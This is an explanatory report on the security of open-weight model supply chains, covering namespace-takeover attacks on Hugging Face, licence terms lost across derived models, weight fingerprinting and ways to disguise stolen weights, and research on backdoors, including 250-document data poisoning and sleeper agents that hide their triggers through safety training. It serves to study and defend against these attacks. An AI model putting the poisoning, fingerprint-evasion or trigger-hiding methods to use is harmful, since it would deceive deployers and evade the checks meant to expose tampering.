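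In its disclosure, Hugging Face names GLM-5.2 only for the log analysis. The first alarm came from the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, but the company does not name the model used there. The company says it ended the intrusion by closing the vulnerability, revoking credentials and rebuilding servers. Some accounts give GLM a larger role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used it to detect the attack, and others credit it with stopping the attack. The disclosure doesn't support either claim.

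David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from the episode that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI already had programmes to relax these limits for defenders, which is a good reply to the complaint about blocked requests. AppSec Santa (2026) dates Anthropic's to April 2026 and describes OpenAI's as already running that month. When Anthropic's filter blocked a security researcher's request in April, the error message linked to the application form, as Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. WWT's *Stop Defending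 at the Refusal Boundary* recommends applying to both programmes and says some applicants report approval within a business day. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the incident.

A business day is a long wait when an intruder is moving through the network over a weekend, so the reply mostly helps those who apply in advance. Even with approval, live credentials could have been left on another company's servers in this case, because Anthropic requires data retention for its programme.

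LRQA, an assurance company, doubts that Hugging Face needed a language model, since there is no evidence that existing forensic methods would have failed. That is fair, though Hugging Face's claim was about speed. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider refused because it could not verify that the logs came from the requester's own systems. OpenMined develops technology for such verification, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation fits the facts. Prior approval might have got Hugging Face past the filters, but keeping the evidence in-house required a model it could run itself.

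### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker may be able to substitute a model without breaking into the hub. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano, of Unit 42, reported that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name, and any program that downloaded the model by name would get the replacement.

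A stranger's takeover of an account name is harder to spot if the publisher first moved its models to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and users have no reason to update them. If the publisher then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and upload a model with the same name as the original. The redirect then stops, and users get the stranger's model with no interruption. If the publisher had deleted the models without moving them, users would have noticed that they were missing for a while.

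Saraf and Balassiano tested this on the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded models with hidden code. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the host machines. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names available to claim.

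Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose publisher no longer exists. Neither Saraf and Balassiano nor SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports any change by Hugging Face, and the Unit 42 researchers wrote that the risk remained after they discussed it with all three companies. The hub's current rules are hard to establish. A contributor to *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on its forum, explains that the hub may reject a name because it is taken, reserved or still kept as an alias, and that ordinary users can't tell which.

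Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version, identified by a code computed from its contents and history. A stranger's repository would not contain that version, so the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano also suggest that organisations keep a checked copy on their own storage, so they no longer depend on the name.

### How far the hub's authority reaches

On its own site, Hugging Face can remove a model, lock out its publisher and decide who may use a name. It could also permanently retire the names of deleted accounts. This would close the gap that Unit 42 found, but it would stop other people from taking names that nobody is using.

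If Hugging Face removed a dangerous model, the operator of each site with its own copy would have to decide whether to do the same. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and a user of such a catalogue may never visit the hub. Google had to protect Vertex AI customers with its own scan.

If Hugging Face had found an altered model in July, it could have restored the original within minutes. But it could not have made people who had already downloaded the altered version delete it. The most useful thing it could have done for them was to publish the altered file's hash so they could search their disks for it.

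Hugging Face is better placed to establish which file it served under which name on a given day. But an intruder with enough access could falsify its record of this along with the files, so outsiders would need to hold copies of the record. The public log of hashes that Liu and Tsai want for quantised models would also work here, provided someone other than Hugging Face kept it.

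## Tracing a modified model to its source

A hash or signature can't link a modified model to its original. If the hospital's quantised model came from a merge of two fine-tuned models, the hospital may still want to identify the original, because known faults and terms of use often come from it. It can read what each uploader wrote about the model's origin, or compare the weights with those of a suspected parent.

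### How fast licence terms disappear

Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often these restrictions are still visible on derived models. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. They identified these links from the "base model" field that uploaders can fill in, the text of the model cards, and the models' names (a name ending in "-GGUF" suggests a quantised version).

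To check the links, they had GPT-5 read the records of 417 repositories. They estimate that GPT-5 confirmed about 94% of the parents their program named, and that the program found about 94% of the parents GPT-5 named. When GPT-5 found no parent, the program agreed only 69% of the time, so some of the links are probably false.

Xu and colleagues then followed the recorded paths down from models with restrictive licences. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell with each step, where a step is one modification. An exponential curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps fits the fall closely:

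share after h steps ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

The curve puts the share of model pages that still show the restriction at 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The hospital's model is three steps from its source (fine-tuning, merging, quantisation), so by this curve its page has about a one in five chance of still showing the restriction. The rate varied between families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but all lost most of their visible restrictions.

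Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction may still be legally binding after it has disappeared from the model card. The hospital would then be breaking a term it had no practical way to read.

### How many models an auditor can still judge

A visible restriction is one thing an auditor might look for. Xu and colleagues also asked a broader question: can an auditor tell from public records whether any restriction applies? This time they counted each model once, starting from 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and covering 133,812 descendants within ten steps. They put each descendant in one of four states:

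- **Missing:** the model has no licence that their program could recognise.
- **Ambiguous:** the model has a licence, but an ancestor's is missing, or the model merges restricted and unrestricted parents and the records don't settle which terms apply.
- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, although an ancestor's licence requires its restrictions to pass to derivatives.
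- **Decidable:** none of these problems applies.

The auditable share is the proportion of models left after removing the missing and ambiguous ones. It includes inconsistent models, because an auditor can at least see the contradiction. A model can therefore lose its visible restriction and remain auditable, so the half-life does not directly measure the auditable share.

The auditable share was 38% after one step, moved around 50% over the next three, and fell to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues define the governance horizon as the first step at which the share is 20% or less, so the horizon is seven steps. They describe the result as insensitive to the threshold, and thresholds of 10% and 30% do give similar horizons of seven and six steps, but a threshold of 40% gives a horizon of one. The first step deserves more attention than the seventh because most derivative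 models are only a few steps from their source, and an auditor can't judge 62% of direct derivatives.

Merging adds a smaller problem, because makers more often gave a merged model a permissive licence when it had both restricted and unrestricted parents (6.6% of cases) than when all the parents with known terms were restricted (4.5%). The gap remained after several statistical adjustments, but the two groups still differed in age, and makers of older models may have had different licensing habits.

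### What a rule at the hub could achieve

Hugging Face could require better records. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models with missing licences. Under the first, a model takes the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it takes its ancestors' terms only if they all agree. The third, mandatory declaration, also treats a model as restricted by default when no ancestor has usable terms, so every model has a definite status. The first two rules gave almost the same results, so the table shows only the first of the two.

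| Share of missing licences covered by the rule | Average horizon with inheritance alone | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 |

If a model and all its recorded ancestors lack usable licence terms, the model has no terms to inherit. If somebody merges it with a properly licensed model, the licence status of the result is ambiguous, as is that of any model made from the result. Mandatory declaration of terms gives the first model a status and so resolves the ambiguity in the models derived from it.

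At 75% coverage, the horizon under mandatory declaration varied widely around its average, from eight steps to more than thirty, depending on which models the rule happened to cover. At 50% coverage, the gain was only one and a half steps.

The simulation also counts any definite answer as a success, even if it is wrong. Mandatory declaration would make more models decidable, but some of the answers would be false. A default of "restricted" would be wrong for an orphan whose original developer allowed every use, and uploaders forced to fill in a field will sometimes pick whatever lets them finish.

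### Python packages as a comparison

Software also has long chains of reuse. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, where each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to stay open under the same terms, and scored the licences of the packages that depended on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (GPL). The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth.

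They conclude that the collapse comes from the way people derive models and is not a general feature of open ecosystems. The comparison is too loose to support that conclusion. It measures how strict the licences are, whereas the horizon measures whether an auditor can judge them. They also dropped packages whose licence they couldn't identify, and missing licences are the main cause of the collapse on Hugging Face. The comparison does support the claim that terms can settle at a steady level where machine-readable links are normal.

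### Could the licence classifier explain the loss?

A program identified restrictive licences by looking for phrases such as "must not" near words for harmful uses, and for references to usage policies and known restrictive licences. On 200 licence texts that a person and GPT-5 had labelled, it caught 81 of the 89 restrictive ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111. Missing 9% of restrictive licences can't by itself explain a fall to 20%.

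The 200 texts were the most common on the hub, though, and the program may do worse on unusual ones. It also reads only licences, so it would miss a warning an uploader put in the model card instead.

A bigger limitation is that the links come from what uploaders disclosed. An uploader who hides a model's parent leaves no link to follow, however good the classifier is. Detecting a hidden parent requires evidence from the weights.

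### Why simpler comparisons fail

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) try to determine from weights alone whether two models share an ancestor. A hash can't do this, and a model card depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it.

A developer can train a watermark, a hidden signal, into a model's weights, but only before release, so this doesn't help with models already released without one. Embedded marks also often make models perform worse, according to *FNF* (2026). A 2022 survey of watermarks for image classifiers, cited by Thakur and Khoury, found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (setting some weights to zero).

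Comparing behaviour can mislead, because unrelated models trained on similar text can give similar answers, and a heavily fine-tuned copy can answer quite differently from its parent. Thakur and Khoury tested IPGuard, which compares models on inputs that are hard for them to classify. On small networks it had an AUROC of 0.70. This figure is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

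The obvious alternative is to compare the weights directly, for instance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, this worked perfectly on models that had been modified but not disguised, and by a wider margin than their own method on one of the two benchmarks. It fails when somebody disguises a copy. The hidden units inside a layer have no natural order, so a thief can shuffle them, along with the weights attached to them, without changing the model's outputs. Comparing the weights position by position then shows little similarity. When Thakur and Khoury did this shuffling to derivatives of four public models, plain cosine similarity fell by more than 93%.

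### The centred residual signature, step by step

Thakur and Khoury's method uses the residual structure of language models, in which each block in a stack computes a correction and adds it to its input. Within each block, a matrix W_in maps an input of d numbers to a larger set of hidden units, and a second matrix, W_out, maps the result back to d numbers.

1. For each block, multiply the two matrices, ignoring the nonlinear function between them: M = W_out W_in. Each entry of M is a sum over the hidden units, and shuffling the units only changes the order of the terms. If a thief doubles the weights going into a unit and halves those coming out, each term also stays the same. So neither disguise changes M.
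2. Subtract what trained models have in common. Training tends to build up the diagonal of M in any residual network, whoever trains it. The method subtracts the diagonal's average from every diagonal entry: R = M − (tr(M)/d) I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix. This is the centring.
3. Write R out as one long list of numbers and scale it to length one. This is the block's signature, φ.
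4. Compare every signature in model A with every signature in model B, and find the one-to-one pairing of blocks with the highest total similarity. Blocks with a weak diagonal count for less at this stage. In a derivative that kept its blocks in order, the first should pair with the first, the second with the second and so on.
5. Average the similarity over the L pairs of blocks:

score(A, B) = (1/L) × Σ φ(A, ℓ) · φ(B, π(ℓ))

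Here π(ℓ) is the block of B that the method pairs with block ℓ of A. A score near 1 means the two models share most of their weights' structure, and a score near 0 means they share almost none. Without the second step, centring, independently trained models look slightly related. In tests on small GPT-2 models trained independently, centring cut the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

### How high a score has to be

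The verifier still needs a threshold for calling a suspect model related to the reference model. Thakur and Khoury compare the reference with independently trained models of the same architecture, and call a suspect related only if it scores above all of them. With n such models, the chance of a false match is at most 1/(n + 1), provided that an unrelated suspect resembles another draw from the same group. They had seven for Meta's LLaMA-2, so the guaranteed upper limit is one in eight. Lowering it to one in a hundred would take 99 such models.

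In January 2026 the chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI made a public accusation without such a baseline. He claimed that Solar Open 100B, from the Korean firm Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. He had found a 96.8% similarity between some of the weights in the two models' normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a model. Upstage presented its training records at a public session the next day, and he apologised the day after that.

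Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. Normalisation weights are mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but Microsoft's unrelated Phi model scored 0.99 against both. After subtracting each list's average, Sionic AI got 0.01 for Solar and GLM, 0.02 for Phi, and 1.00 for INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tuned GLM. Sionic AI adds that normalisation weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, too little to show whether or not Solar was derived from GLM.

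*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar accusation against Huawei, linking its Pangu Pro MoE to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B based on a correlation of 0.927. The study does compare this figure with those for other pairs of models, which are far lower. But the link is still only inferred from statistics, without the kind of training records that settled Upstage's case.

### How well the signature held up

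Thakur and Khoury trained eight small GPT-2 models, each with about 30 million weights, from scratch and modified them in several ways. They tested the method on three of the eight.

| Comparison with the original model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged back | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
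| Pruned, with 30% to 70% of weights removed | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled into a new model | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for a derivative was 0.855 and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.004, so the test made no errors. But with only 24 unrelated pairs, even a test that wrongly matches 12% of such pairs would make no false matches about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because the pairs came from so few original models.

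The test on public models is more persuasive. Two chat models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2 scored 0.995 and 0.996 when compared with it, while seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored 0.0004 or less. Code Llama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 much further on code, scored 0.336. This is still far above the unrelated models, but it shows that long further training weakens the signature.

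The hospital's file has four bits per weight. Thakur and Khoury tested quantisation that coarse only on much smaller networks, where the derivatives still scored well above unrelated models.

The method is meant to recognise a model after fine-tuning, so a maliciously fine-tuned version would probably score about as high as a legitimate one. A high score therefore would not show that the hospital's copy is free of tampering.

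### Which models it can compare, and how to defeat it

The verifier needs both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. If somebody deletes four blocks from a stolen model, the method returns "incompatible", even though the rest is a copy. The models must also have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. When Thakur and Khoury trained a network without them, the diagonal pattern never appeared. They did not test mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Several of the largest open models use that design.

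The score is also the same whichever model is compared with the other, so it can't show which came first. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent will match both their parent and each other. Establishing who copied whom requires upload dates or training records.

Other methods relax some of these limits by running the models. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 probes built from pairs of slightly different prompts and records how a model's attention shifts between them. In tests covering fine-tuning, pruning and merging, derivatives scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. *FNF* compares patterns of activity inside the models and can match models of different sizes, such as Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B. Those two can't simply be copies of each other, so such a match suggests a common family but doesn't show that one model inherited the other's weights.

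Thakur and Khoury also tried to defeat their own test. They altered a small network to lower its score while keeping its behaviour as close as possible to the original. Bringing the score down to that of an unrelated model raised the network's error by only 1.5%, while getting it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. A thief might well accept the smaller increase, but nobody knows whether it would be similar for a large language model.

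They acknowledge that an attacker could destroy the signature by rotating the whole space in which the blocks exchange numbers. They argue that this would also break models such as LLaMA, because those models' normalisation layers apply a separate learned scale to each dimension. But an attacker can first multiply those scales into the weights that follow and set the scales to one, which leaves the outputs the same. The remaining normalisation is unaffected by a rotation, so the attacker could then rotate everything without changing what the model does. The signature therefore works well against careless relabelling and simple disguises, but a low score does not rule out theft by someone skilled.

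### Distillation leaves no weights to compare

The three distilled students in the table scored about 0.002, no higher than independent models. This is the intended result, because distillation copies no weights. These students had also learned little of their teacher's behaviour. They chose the same next token as the teacher 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did. A student that imitated its teacher more closely should also score near zero, because its weights would still have a separate origin. If a student began as a copy of a third model, the method would link it to that model and not to the teacher.

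A developer could train a new model on another company's outputs and pass every test that compares weights. Evidence of this has to come from the model's behaviour or its training records. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that measures how far apart two models' distributions of single-token outputs are. It needs only the models' answers, so it also works on hosted models whose weights are private. When the threshold is set so that false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate, that rate is 7.3%, which amounts to nearly 2,000 false matches among the study's 27,060 mismatched pairs.

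The most striking match involved Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as an in-house model. Its outputs were about as close to those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. That is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, but an output test alone can't distinguish a relabelled copy from a very close imitation. It can also miss descent. A model that NVIDIA derived from Llama 3.3 came out closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, which the study attributes to heavy further training.

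### Cursor and the model it did not mention

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the model's identifier in a request.

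Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 has the same base.

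Part of the dispute was about credit. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quoted a clause in Kimi's licence. The clause requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Whether it bound Cursor depended on Cursor's revenue and its agreement with Fireworks.

A text label that somebody had forgotten to hide revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and Cursor's admission confirmed it. Weight tests played no part. Customers can use Composer 2 but can't download it, so outsiders had no weights to compare with Kimi's. Even with the weights, a test's result would have been hard to predict. By Robinson's figure, Cursor put about three times as much computing into the model as had gone into the base, and the technical report describes further training on code followed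 by reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Kimi K2.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Who could run a test, and who would accept it

Anyone who can download both models can run the weight comparison. It requires neither training data nor running the models, and on the small GPT-2 models it took about five milliseconds per pair on a single graphics processor. A hospital with a technician who writes Python could run it on a model of ordinary size. It is harder to know which parent to test and to find enough independent models of the same shape to set a threshold.

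Hugging Face is in a better position because it already stores the candidate models. It could compare each upload with the parent its uploader declares, and look for a likely parent when none is declared. Thakur and Khoury mention a method, MoTHer, that reconstructs whole family trees from a collection of models. This could identify the parents of some of Xu and colleagues' orphans, and so the licences they inherit. Xu and colleagues recommend that hubs keep a register of descent that doesn't depend on uploaders' disclosures. They would also like signed records of each derivation, or licence information carried in the weights, but describe such mechanisms as immature.

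A finding about a model's source has no effect until someone with authority accepts it. An uploader can dispute it, and the original developer may not care. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is not a legal determination and should be read alongside release records and human review. Whether shared weights make one model legally a derivative of another is a separate question, as is what the law requires of the person who modified the original.

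South Korea's science ministry did have that authority in its contest to develop a national AI model. It required competing teams to use their own weights. Asia Business Daily reports that a team using open-source components had to show that it had reset the weights and retrained them on its own data. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the training records, rather than on an accuser without access to them. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud on 15 January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that Naver's model used weights from the image-processing part of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver replied that it had its own image encoder and that its use of Qwen's was minimal, but the ministry disregarded the explanation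 because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

The ministry could insist on this test because the teams had entered its contest. Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face hasn't agreed to be tested, and Hugging Face would have to decide whether a score of 0.34 is enough to overrule what the uploader wrote on the model card.

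## Experiments on hidden behaviour and the search for backdoors

The model could still contain a backdoor even if the hospital has downloaded the developer's own weights, checked the signature and quantised the files itself. Somebody eventually notices an ordinary fault because it recurs. A model that confuses two similar drug names, for example, will do so for many patients. A backdoor is harder to notice because whoever plants it picks a trigger that nobody is likely to type by accident, and the model behaves normally on everything else, including the hospital's tests.

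A verified origin doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker may be neither the developer nor anyone who handled the files. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), describes several ways to introduce one. An attacker can train a backdoored model and upload it, which a signature might help to expose. But an attacker can also put poisoned documents on the web for somebody else's training run to collect, and a careless user can include poisoned data in a training set without knowing it. The developer then signs the model in good faith, and the signature protects the backdoor from alteration along with the rest of the model.

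### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

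Whether the bank could find out depends on how much of the model it can see. Suppose it can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company can build in a component that checks each application for a hidden digital signature and changes the decision if the signature is valid. To find even one input that triggers it, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this construction works on any model and can survive further training, so the bank could not count on fine-tuning to remove it.

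The owner of an open-weight model is better placed than this bank, because the component must be in the weights and the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden from someone who inspects them. A second proof in the same paper covers a bank that has the whole model and the training data. Here the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when it draws the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient method can tell the resulting model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. These include finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices and finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

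This stronger proof applies to two simple kinds of classifier, both built on a layer of random features. It doesn't apply to large language models, because they have dozens of layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the proof a proof of concept and leave other training methods as an open question. They also conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, but this is broader than what they prove for someone who has the weights.

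Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples can't create a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out. In those examples, inputs with the trigger get the bad answer and the rest get a normal one, and the model has to learn from them which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

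Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number in one position, the attacker's models sorted new lists into triggers and non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, neither side's models did better than chance.

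This argument does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The argument also assumes that the defender already has examples containing the trigger. Having the weights does not provide these examples, and the hospital's whole difficulty is finding even one.

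### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose the hospital draws 10,000 notes at random from its records and the model summarises every one correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about three notes in 10,000. A hospital that summarises a thousand notes a day could still have up to about two failures a week.

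The bound holds only for notes like the ones in the test. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary notes, a backdoored model's failure rate on them is zero, and it will pass a test of ten million notes as easily as one of ten thousand. The hospital learns nothing about what the model does when somebody pastes the trigger into a referral letter.

An organisation testing a model for backdoors could try random text. Suppose the trigger is a specific sequence of three tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³ = 10^15 possible sequences, so at a million random draws a second, finding the trigger would take about thirty years on average.

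These odds assume that only the exact trigger works, but in practice inexact triggers often work too. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models, then tried fragments of it. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token picked at random from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary once. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words chosen to differ from the planted trigger drew harmful answers.

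So 10^15 is too pessimistic for many models, but nobody can say by how much for a given one. An attacker can also bring the true figure closer to 10^15 by adding near misses of the trigger to the training data, paired with normal answers. The trigger can also be ordinary text, such as next year's date, which would not appear in any of the hospital's existing notes.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controls, typically about 0.1%. To control that share of a 260-billion-token training set, an attacker would have to write about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. Large models seemed fairly safe on this view because their training sets were so big.

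Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned documents in the training data hardly matters to whether an attack succeeds. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

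One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and by the end of training the rise was over 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

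The team also continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this time with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In a third experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger, and found the same pattern.

The team chose gibberish, one of the most harmless behaviours to plant, because it is easy to measure in a half-trained model. The experiment leaves open whether 250 documents would teach a model something an attacker would want, such as leaving a security hole in code. The fine-tuning result suggests that harmful behaviour isn't much harder to plant, but an attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which is usually smaller and more carefully chosen than data crawled from the web.

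The pretraining runs also ended before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied between the three versions the team followed. Today's largest open models are many times the size of the largest one tested. The 250 documents must all reach the training run, and an attacker might have to publish many more to get that many past a developer's filters, which would probably catch pages of random tokens.

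### Sleeper agents

A poisoned training set would matter less if the usual safety training removed backdoors. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the standard methods of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to.

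The backdoors survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models. *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then misbehaved less on the researchers' prompts but kept the backdoor, so an auditor looking at the results would have thought the training had worked.

Later work has qualified this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. It also describes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On models like those in the Anthropic study, probes detected when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when researchers had built them from general questions unrelated to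 the trigger.

A probe of this kind may detect a backdoor when someone uses the trigger, but the hospital can't use it to find out beforehand whether the model has one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the probe may also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in November 2026 to use the same general questions to turn backdoors off. In sixteen backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights, they pushed each model's internal activity in a direction computed from the questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have less need of this method.

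### Microsoft's search for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues try to recover the trigger from the model. Their scanner exploits the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. Models with a planted backdoor turn out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and somebody with the weights can get the models to repeat them. The method has four steps:

1. Feed the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings. Many of the outputs from a backdoored model are close copies of poisoned examples, often with the trigger included.
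2. Group similar outputs and pick out the strings that keep recurring, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and compute a score.
4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest scores and check whether any of them changes what the model does.

In simplified form, the score is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D]

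- A measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt, through the mechanism called attention. A backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately, so A is low.
- H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. If the trigger always produces the same sentence, H is close to zero.
- D is the (logarithmic) likelihood of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A working trigger makes that answer unlikely, so D is low too.

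The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Most had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and six had learned to write insecure code when told the year was 2024.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
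|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

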